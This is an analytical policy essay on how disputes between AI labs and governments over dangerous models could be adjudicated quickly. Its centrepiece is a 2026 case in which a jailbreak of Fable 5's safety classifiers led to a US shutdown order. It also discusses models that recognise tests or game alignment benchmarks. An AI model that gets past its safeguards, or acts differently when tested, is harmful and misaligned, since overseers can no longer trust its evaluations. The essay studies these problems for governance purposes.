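# Fast institutions for resolving technical disputes between AI labs and governments

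## What is a technical dispute about a dangerous model, and what would settling it require?

A technical dispute about an AI model is a disagreement about a fact that tests or evidence could in principle settle, such as whether the model can help an amateur make a weapon. The parties are usually a lab (a company that trains large AI models) and a government with the power to restrict what the lab offers. Labs, government bodies and nonprofits all test the labs' models, and their results can conflict. Someone then has to decide whose conclusions to act on, often within days. A delay can give a dangerous model time to do harm, or keep people from using a harmless one that has been switched off.

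In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI lab Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5, days after its launch. It was the most capable model Anthropic had released to the public at the time. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, complained that "we have no neutral way to settle it". One neutral way would be adjudication, in which a third party hears both sides and then decides. How much an adjudicator could settle depends on the kind of claim in dispute.

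### Four kinds of claim

Claims about a model's capability are more useful when they describe what it lets a user do beyond what existing tools already allow, a difference known as the capability gain, or uplift. In 2023 an MIT course asked non-scientist students to find out whether chatbots could help them cause a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had suggested four candidate pathogens and explained how to generate them from synthetic DNA. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues replied in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that browsing Wikipedia gives substantially similar pointers. Both could be right, because the exercise showed what the chatbots would produce, but measuring uplift requires a comparison group that works without them. Models have improved enormously since then, but the argument still takes this form.

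Claims about safeguards concern how well a model's refusals, filters and monitoring hold. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past them, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The Fable 5 dispute was at least partly about safeguards. Officials had flagged a technique, and Anthropic denied that it was dangerous, noting that rival models could do the same. That reply is partly about uplift, which is whether an attacker gains anything by using the technique. A tester who has the prompt and the model can check directly whether the prompt gets past the safeguards.

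Claims about whether a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its developers did not intend, are the hardest of the four to settle. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely in the models it covers. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence for this, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and Anthropic acknowledges in the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, and high scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the models to game them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, assessed Anthropic's argument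 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, but found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence.

Threshold claims concern whether a model has crossed a line that a company or a law has set in advance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has such a line for AI that speeds up AI research. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when two things hold:

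- It observes or expects capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- AI automation, rather than more computing power or other inputs, is plausibly the reason.

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's own main benchmark analysis gave about 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. By early November Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thought Anthropic had already met it.

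More measurement would narrow that disagreement but not end it, because a threshold dispute is partly about a number and partly about how to read the rule. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate, but METR compared the recent pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, which included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic. METR also estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the speedup, but called that figure subjective.

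How much risk to accept is a separate question from all of these. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but still thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even if two readers accepted both findings, one could want the models withdrawn and the other want nothing done, and no further test would resolve that disagreement.

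### Where the facts run out

The American nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg thought it too simple to say that scientists establish the facts and politicians decide what to do about them. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), he coined the word "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can put to science but that science cannot answer.

His main example was low-level radiation. A dose of 30 roentgens doubles the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that standard-setters then thought acceptable for the public, should raise the rate by 0.15/30, or 0.5 per cent. Confirming an effect that small by experiment would take about eight billion mice at 95 per cent confidence, or 195 million at 60 per cent. Another example was the catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers calculated odds of around one in ten million per reactor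 per year, but the calculation omits any kind of failure that nobody has thought of. Checking the odds directly would mean running something like 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

The same arithmetic limits AI testing. If a model behaves well in *n* independent trials, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that it misbehaves less often than about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean trials, that bound is one in a thousand, which could still mean thousands of failures a day for a model that handles millions of requests. The bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and they don't if the model can recognise a test. One working jailbreak is enough to show that safeguards can fail, but no finite number of failed attempts can show that they cannot. Weinberg made the same point about environmental hazards when he argued that no finite experiment can prove that anything is totally harmless.

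Weinberg wanted society to use science to settle every question it could, and to handle the rest in other ways. In the dispute over supersonic airliners, he regarded the link between sunlight and skin cancer as settled science. He considered the effect of engine exhaust on the ozone layer partly trans-scientific, and thought formal hearings before a body with power to decide might help with it. He left the decision about whether to build the aircraft to politics. Hearings appealed to him because they push experts to admit where their knowledge stops. He complained that neither side in the radiation controversy had been quite willing to say that the question was unresolvable. But he doubted that a procedure run by lawyers could reliably distinguish competent scientists from incompetent ones.

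A letter to the journal that had published the essay, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, called for separating questions that science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet. This distinction matters for AI because the shortage of ways to measure misalignment may be temporary, and a dispute that nobody can settle this year might be routine to settle in three years.

The more damaging reply came from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law. *The Fifth Branch* (1990) studied the scientists who advise US regulators such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Expertise and Regulatory Science* later restated its conclusion that no line between science and policy exists in advance, and that advisers and officials draw one as they give and take advice. *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (1993) used the argument against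 the "science court", an idea associated with the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, in which scientific judges would rule on facts and leave values to others. It argued that regulators work with thin evidence, contested methods and legal deadlines, and that the stakes give every side a reason to press its own reading. Under those conditions, how experts read the data depends partly on how willing they are to accept false alarms to avoid missing dangers.

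Her case of Alar, a chemical that apple growers used, shows how. EPA staff concluded from animal studies that Alar posed a significant cancer risk and should come off the market promptly. The agency's outside scientific panel looked at the same studies and judged all of them too flawed for a numerical risk estimate. The two groups disagreed about how good evidence has to be before a regulator acts on it, which is both a scientific and a policy question. Jasanoff has also observed that scientists, officials and interest groups call a matter "science" or "policy" depending on who they want to have the right to interpret it. Similarly, a lab that calls a dispute technical is arguing that engineers should settle it, and a government that invokes national security is arguing that officials should.

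Jasanoff's 1993 argument relies on four American cases chosen as illustrations, which show that fact and policy often mix, not that they always do. Whether a given prompt defeats a given filter, for example, is almost purely a question of fact. But she is surely right about uplift and thresholds, where somebody must choose the comparison group or the baseline before measuring anything. Her preferred remedy, repeated consultation between the agency and its advisers, is expensive by her own account and would be hard to fit into a week. She also wanted to keep the scientists' role institutionally separate from the policymaker's, so in practice she is closer to Weinberg than she seems. An adjudicator can accommodate both views by answering narrow questions and publishing the judgment calls behind each answer.

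### Speed, independence and capture

Speed is the time from a complaint to a usable decision. A usable decision need not be final. An interim order, such as one to temporarily withdraw a model, can apply until the adjudicator rules. METR's study of AI-driven research at Anthropic gives a sense of the current pace. METR had access to the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published on 5 November, 85 days after its access began. METR was not ruling on a dispute, but its careful outside review took that long even with the lab cooperating.

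Independence has four parts: who appoints the judges, who pays them, what evidence they can see, and whether they can publish what they find. Two METR reviews from autumn 2026 show that a review can have more of one part and less of another. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but removed nothing. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far deeper access, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The public could read all of the October review's reasoning about limited evidence, but could not inspect the richer evidence behind the November verdict.

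Financial and social ties between evaluators and labs are a further complication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among its requirements for evaluators, and disqualifies those that hold shares in the lab or depend on it financially or operationally. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the commentator SE Gyges still considers METR too close to Anthropic, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

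A body is captured when its judgment is bent towards the interests of those it judges, or of the politicians who control it. Rules on appointment and funding are visible from the start, but capture shows only in how a body decides, and may not show even there. Environmentalists suspected the Alar panel of siding with industry. Jasanoff records the suspicion without endorsing it, but it still did damage, because the public ended up trusting an environmental group's risk assessment over the EPA's, even though the group had relied partly on studies the panel had rejected. A government can also get more sympathetic advice by choosing different scientists, without pressuring any of them. In the late 1970s, when the EPA's official advisers found fault with its case for a new ozone standard, the agency sought advice from a second, more sympathetic committee.

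A body that does well on one of these tests tends to do worse on another. Judging a new model in days takes people who already know such models well, and most of them learned by working in the labs or alongside them. Labs grant deep access on condition of confidentiality, which limits publication. A body that refuses the industry's money and staff will probably depend on the government for both, which is awkward when the government is a party to the dispute. A quick decision may also come before the evidence is complete. Weinberg described small-scale experiments in Idaho that had cast doubt on the emergency cooling of reactors. Further experiment and analysis could have settled the matter, but it had become a public controversy, and he feared that political pressure would force an improper decision before the scientists had finished.

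### Who is bound, and who has to prove what

A decision-maker may ignore an advisory finding but must accept a binding one. In Jasanoff's account of the sweetener aspartame, the FDA asked three scientists to hear the evidence on its safety. They wanted more tests on whether it caused brain tumours, but the FDA approved it for certain uses without waiting. The Alar panel's view was also advisory, yet the EPA felt that it could not act promptly against the panel's advice. Formal status evidently explains only part of a finding's force, and much of the rest comes from the risk to an official of overruling the experts in public. Weinberg's example of a binding procedure was the American reactor licensing board, whose approval an applicant needed in order to build. Binding power ends arguments sooner, though it also makes the body more worth capturing. That power can be limited to questions of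 fact. For example, a panel might rule conclusively that a jailbreak works and leave the government to decide whether the model stays on sale.

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence leaves a question open. Before the licensing board, the applicant bore the burden, and the standard was "reasonable assurance" of public safety. A standard like this matters because no lab could prove its model harmless. Putting the burden on the government creates a different problem if officials will not disclose their grounds. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic complained that it had seen almost none of the evidence. A lab can also take on the burden itself. According to a summary carried by the investment platform Webull, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026 because it had become less certain, although it thought its existing arguments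 would probably still support "very low".

Who bears the burden of proof can decide a case. When METR examined Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, most of the tests of how well the newest model could work on its own had become too easy to be informative, and Anthropic was relying mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk but called the evidence inadequate to establish it. On that evidence, Anthropic would lose if it had to prove safety but win if its critics had to prove danger.

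## What happened when the US government and Anthropic disagreed about Fable 5?

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By Friday night nobody could use it, and it did not return until 1 July. In the meantime, Anthropic and the US Commerce Department disagreed about how much a jailbreak had exposed. They settled the dispute by negotiation, with no outside body to rule on it.

### From release to shutdown

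Anthropic launched two products that Tuesday from one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use Anthropic's models to find and patch flaws in important software. Anthropic says the underlying model is better at finding and exploiting such flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 therefore came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and divert them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

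Before the launch, participants in a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, spent more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. But the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, had "made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window". Anthropic disclosed this in the launch post. Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) left it out, listing UK AISI among the testers and saying that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. That was accurate, but anyone who read only the statement would have thought the safeguards had held up better than they had.

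The two sides also disagree about what the government had agreed to. Anthropic told the news site Axios that it had explicit approval to deploy Fable 5. Officials complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company had failed to "honor" the 2 June executive order, which set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to new models.

The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials sent Jassy to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak, but also said that the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models were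 a concern. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 pm giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 pm. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbade Anthropic to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to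 *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried in News Times.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 pm, roughly a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent.

### What the two sides disagreed about

Officials and Anthropic agreed that Amazon's researchers had got something out of Fable 5 but disagreed about how much. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Axios's sources spoke only of "portions" of those abilities. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get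 past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too.

It is also unclear how many people had found a way to break the safeguards. Axios reported that the five other companies called officials, but not that each had broken the safeguards. CyberScoop mentioned Amazon and one other researcher. Anthropic believed the government had received one potential jailbreak.

The government may have had better evidence than it showed. According to The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a second-hand account based on press reports, a White House official said that the National Security Agency (NSA) had seen Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". The article does not include the NSA's conclusions.

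Anthropic replied on the Friday night that the finding was narrow. It had watched a demonstration in which the technique turned up a few minor software flaws. All of them were already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic also complained that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It did have a written report that it believed was the basis of the directive, but the government had not told it in writing which finding the directive relied on or why that finding was dangerous.

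Much of this dispute was about uplift. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none of them surpassed the bar Mythos had set. By that reasoning, a jailbreak of Fable 5 mattered much more if it gave attackers Mythos-level help than if it gave them help they could already get elsewhere. Testers with the report and the models could have done much to settle which kind of help the jailbreak gave.

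No test could have settled the other charge, that Anthropic responded recklessly. Officials told Fox Business that the company had dismissed their concerns and claimed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was any retreat, and said that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and that the company had never refused to fix anything. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened".

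If that is right, a quick ruling that the jailbreak was harmless could have narrowed the technical dispute but might not have prevented the order. The two sides also had older grievances that a ruling couldn't have resolved. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan relay, the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had extended access to Mythos beyond a government-approved list, including to a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The company had also spent months fighting the Pentagon over military use of its models.

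### Anthropic's comparison tests

Anthropic published its fullest answer on 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By then it was describing Amazon's finding as a real but minor way around the safeguards. It also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had not only identified a flaw but also written code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic's statement of 12 June had not mentioned this.

The company gave the same tasks to other models. It reported that many less capable ones could identify the same flaws as Fable 5, and named three:

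- its own Claude Opus 4.8
- OpenAI's GPT-5.5
- Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Every model Anthropic tried could produce the exploit demonstration. It named the same three models, GPT-5.4, and four of its own older or smaller models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7). Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

These results are good evidence against the officials' strongest claim. If Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, can write the same exploit, the exploit doesn't show that anyone had reached the full abilities of Mythos 5. Kimi K2.7 is also on the list, and an American export order on Fable 5 doesn't restrict a Chinese model.

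The tests have two weaknesses, though. Anthropic ran them itself, in its own defence, and published neither success rates nor the number of attempts. They also covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, which were apparently easy to find. Weak and strong models can both find easy flaws, so the tests couldn't show whether the technique could release more capability. That would have required trying it on problems that Mythos 5 can solve and the weaker models can't, and Anthropic reported no such test in its post. Anthropic therefore showed that Amazon's report contained no evidence of uplift, but not that the technique couldn't provide any.

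### What outside experts said

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, appears to have been the only outside expert to read Amazon's report during the dispute. Anthropic had sent it to her for an opinion. She told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than the report warranted. In a Luta Security post, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the researchers had got the model to do ordinary defensive work. Some of the flaws in their test code were already public, and the researchers had planted the others. She thought the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because a model that refused such work would be worse at helping defenders.

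Moussouris was well qualified to judge. She sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department and had spent years helping to negotiate exemptions from an international export-control agreement for defensive work. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic had chosen her, and she already had firm views on export controls. According to Axios, the administration regarded the expert Anthropic enlisted as a "radical Democrat". Her reading of the report may well have been right, but it could not settle the dispute with officials who held that view.

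Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. It had more than 40 signatures by 14 June (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) and nearly 150 by 16 June (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The signatories argued that other leading models had the same ability and that the order hurt defenders more than attackers.

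Stamos also said that Fable 5 could produce a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a flaw can be exploited, but that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. A proof of concept helps both attackers and the people trying to fix the flaw. Stamos added that Amazon did not claim to have made Fable 5 search a very large body of code for all its flaws.

The letter shows that many practitioners thought the order was a mistake, but it is weak evidence about Amazon's finding. Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read the report. They relied on her account and their general knowledge of AI models.

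Fewer people backed the government in public, and those who did mostly took its technical conclusion as given. Codenotary, a software security company, argued that the use of export-control powers showed how important policymakers thought these models were to national security. That argument is circular if the question is whether the policymakers were right. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by a lawyer named Loveless, makes a better case, arguing that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that a leading AI model is the kind of dual-use product they exist to govern. But this supports the order only if officials had good reason to think that the jailbreak unlocked something dangerous. According to Lawfare, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as vindication of the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic, a response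 that did not help persuade critics that the dispute was purely technical.

### How the dispute ended

Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington by Sunday 14 June. By Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement, according to Herrera and Nolan. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many specialists in AI security think no developer can meet that standard, and Anthropic had said at launch that it could not meet it with Fable 5. By Thursday Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal.

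The government made its first concession on Friday 26 June, two weeks after the shutdown. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that Lutnick had allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. His letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026), said that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these trusted partners. He did not mention any change for Fable 5. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

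Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and said it blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, and it gave no figure for how often the classifier blocked variations on the technique.

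The fix is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own tests. When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit in those tests. Either the new classifier removed very little danger or the tests missed something. The extra false alarms fit Moussouris's warning that any attempt at a fix would only make the model less useful to defenders. Moussouris titled a later post "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

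Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, then called CAISI and now CAISSI, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This would be the most important technical judgment in the dispute, because it came from inside the department that issued the order. But the centre appears to have made no public statement about this, so the judgment is known only through Anthropic. If the centre's testers did rate the original safeguards that highly, it would be useful to know whether they told Lutnick before 12 June, and whether they thought the Amazon finding changed anything.

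The settlement covered more than the jailbreak. Lutnick wrote that the government had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to a letter seen by Reuters (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. It began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

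None of this shows who was right. Lutnick said that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", but published no analysis. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. They may have decided that the original finding was minor, that the new classifier had fixed a serious problem, or that Anthropic's promises were worth more than continuing the dispute. Each reason would suggest a different response to the next jailbreak.

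### What 18 days achieved, and what was missing

The process was quick by some standards. Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic built and tested a new safeguard and compared Fable 5 with at least eight other models, and the two sides agreed terms for future testing. METR's study of AI-driven research at Anthropic took far longer, though its question was much broader. The technical work in the Fable 5 dispute can evidently be done in weeks, and the comparison tests alone could probably have been done in days. Anthropic was already asserting the tests' main result on the night of the shutdown.

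Written evidence was the first thing missing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, explains that the government sends orders of this kind in letters it does not normally publish. The letter to Anthropic gave no details of the national security concern, so the company had to guess which finding it was answering. A page from the government identifying the finding and the harm it feared would have let Anthropic reply to the right claim on the first day. Secrecy need not have prevented this, since Anthropic already had Amazon's report.

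The two sides had no agreed test either, so neither had to answer the other's argument. Officials pointed out that researchers had got past the safeguards, Anthropic pointed to what other models could do, and both could be right. On the day Mythos 5 returned, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, recommended roughly what was needed: a standing process that would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, try it on models from across the industry and rate its severity. Most of these steps resemble what Anthropic did afterwards on its own behalf.

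No neutral party was in a position to judge the dispute. The Commerce Department issued the order, housed the testers and decided when to lift it. Amazon, whose report started the dispute, was a major investor in Anthropic and a partner in writing the severity scale. Anthropic was testing its own product and had picked the only outside expert who read the report.

The only known deadline was the 90 minutes Anthropic had to comply. The government never had to produce its evidence or reach a decision by a set date, and the order had no known expiry date. So each day of delay put more pressure on Anthropic than on the officials, since the company had lost its best product shortly after filing to go public. That may help explain why Anthropic promised so much to end a dispute over a finding it considered trivial.

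There was also no quick way to appeal on the facts. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, partly on the grounds that it exceeded the government's legal authority. A court could have decided that Lutnick lacked the power to issue the order without considering whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

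## Who judges claims about model danger today?

Six bodies matter most among those that test AI models or check labs' claims about them. None could have settled the Fable 5 dispute, because five can only advise or classify, and the sixth, the European Commission, would be a party to any dispute over its own orders.

| Body | What it may see | What it may decide | Who pays | Who can remove its leaders |
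|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Models that labs offer | Which models count as "covered" | US government | The president |
| CAISSI | Models that labs offer | Nothing binding | US government | The administration |
| European Commission, through its AI Office | General-purpose models on the EU market, on demand | Restrictions, withdrawals and fines | EU budget | The Commission |
| EU scientific panel | Information the Commission obtains for it | Whether to issue an alert | The Commission | The Commission, which appoints the members |
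| UK AISI | Models that labs offer | Nothing binding | UK government | UK ministers |
| METR | Whatever a lab agrees to show | Nothing binding | Mostly donors | Its own board |

### The American testing order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic launched Fable 5. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

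1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's cyber capabilities, and fix the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold.
3. If the model does, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
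4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

All of this is voluntary. The order rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance, but it creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government. A lab that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model has no right under the order to a hearing, an appeal or a reply by a set date. The lab can decline to take part, but agencies keep their existing legal powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control powers against Fable 5.

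*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warned that companies could come to feel they have to comply with the voluntary scheme. There were signs of this almost at once. In June, officials complained that Anthropic had failed to honour the order, although the framework for early access was not due until 1 August.

The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so it offers no way to judge whether a model helps with biological weapons, is misaligned or has crossed a company's threshold for speeding up AI research. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed to other gaps. The order does not define a covered frontier model and provides no new money. The review could also miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the window is too short to find the problem.

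The NSA director's role is the most awkward feature for anyone looking for a neutral judge. The order tells the agencies to set the threshold, then says that "such a determination" is the director's to make, in consultation with other officials. That could mean the threshold, the designation of each model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, and objects that the same official sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside expert able to catch errors. The narrower reading would not help a lab much, because the NSA administers the benchmarking and the benchmarks are classified. A lab might not be able to tell whether a surprising result came from its model or from a flaw in the test.

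There are good reasons to involve the NSA, which knows what a serious state-backed cyberattack looks like and can compare a model's abilities with secret tools that civilian testers have never seen. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so a model that is good at finding flaws is useful to it as well as worrying. It was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, which would make it a poor choice to rule on whether those controls were justified. Its director also has no protection from the White House. Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh in April 2025 without giving a public reason.

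### The lawsuit over the secret framework

The administration says it finished the framework by its August deadline, but it has not published the text. Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The defendants are the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. The complaint describes a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

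The nonprofit argues that nobody outside the executive branch knows what the framework contains, which companies have joined or what law it rests on. Allen (2026) goes further in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, arguing that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. That overstates what the order allows, since the order expressly rules out preclearance. But the framework could work differently in practice, and outsiders can't check without seeing it.

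Within two weeks the government had handed over 132 pages, but the AI critic Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the framework only "very partly". On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of record, including the framework itself, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes a September agreement between the two sides, but on 30 October the government refused to release anything more.

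The White House withheld in full all 30 records, a total of 60 pages, on its framework for reviewing AI before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal, which lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. To withhold that document, the government claimed exemptions for classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and privileged internal communications. The privilege claim looks the weakest, because American courts have generally held that the privilege does not cover a policy once an agency has adopted it. But the claim that the document is classified may be enough on its own to justify withholding it.

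Participating labs have presumably seen the seven pages of rules, but outsiders don't know whether they include any procedure for a lab that disagrees with the NSA. Given the length of the rules, any such procedure would have to be short.

### CAISSI and the White House

CAISSI looks like a more natural referee. Its full name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency within the Commerce Department. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not provide for the public to see the testing and left out other leading labs. EO 14409 gave NIST's director only a consultative role.

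The centre is small and unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has been acting director since. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August.

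Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's ties to the White House had recently become closer, and that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or bury findings that the industry dislikes. Others think the arrangement could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

If the centre did rate Fable 5's original safeguards as highly as Anthropic reported, a direct line to the White House might have given it a chance to say so before the shutdown. But that access would be of little use to a lab if officials could ignore an inconvenient finding without anyone knowing it existed. Regular publication would make that harder, and it is the part of the centre's work that has stopped.

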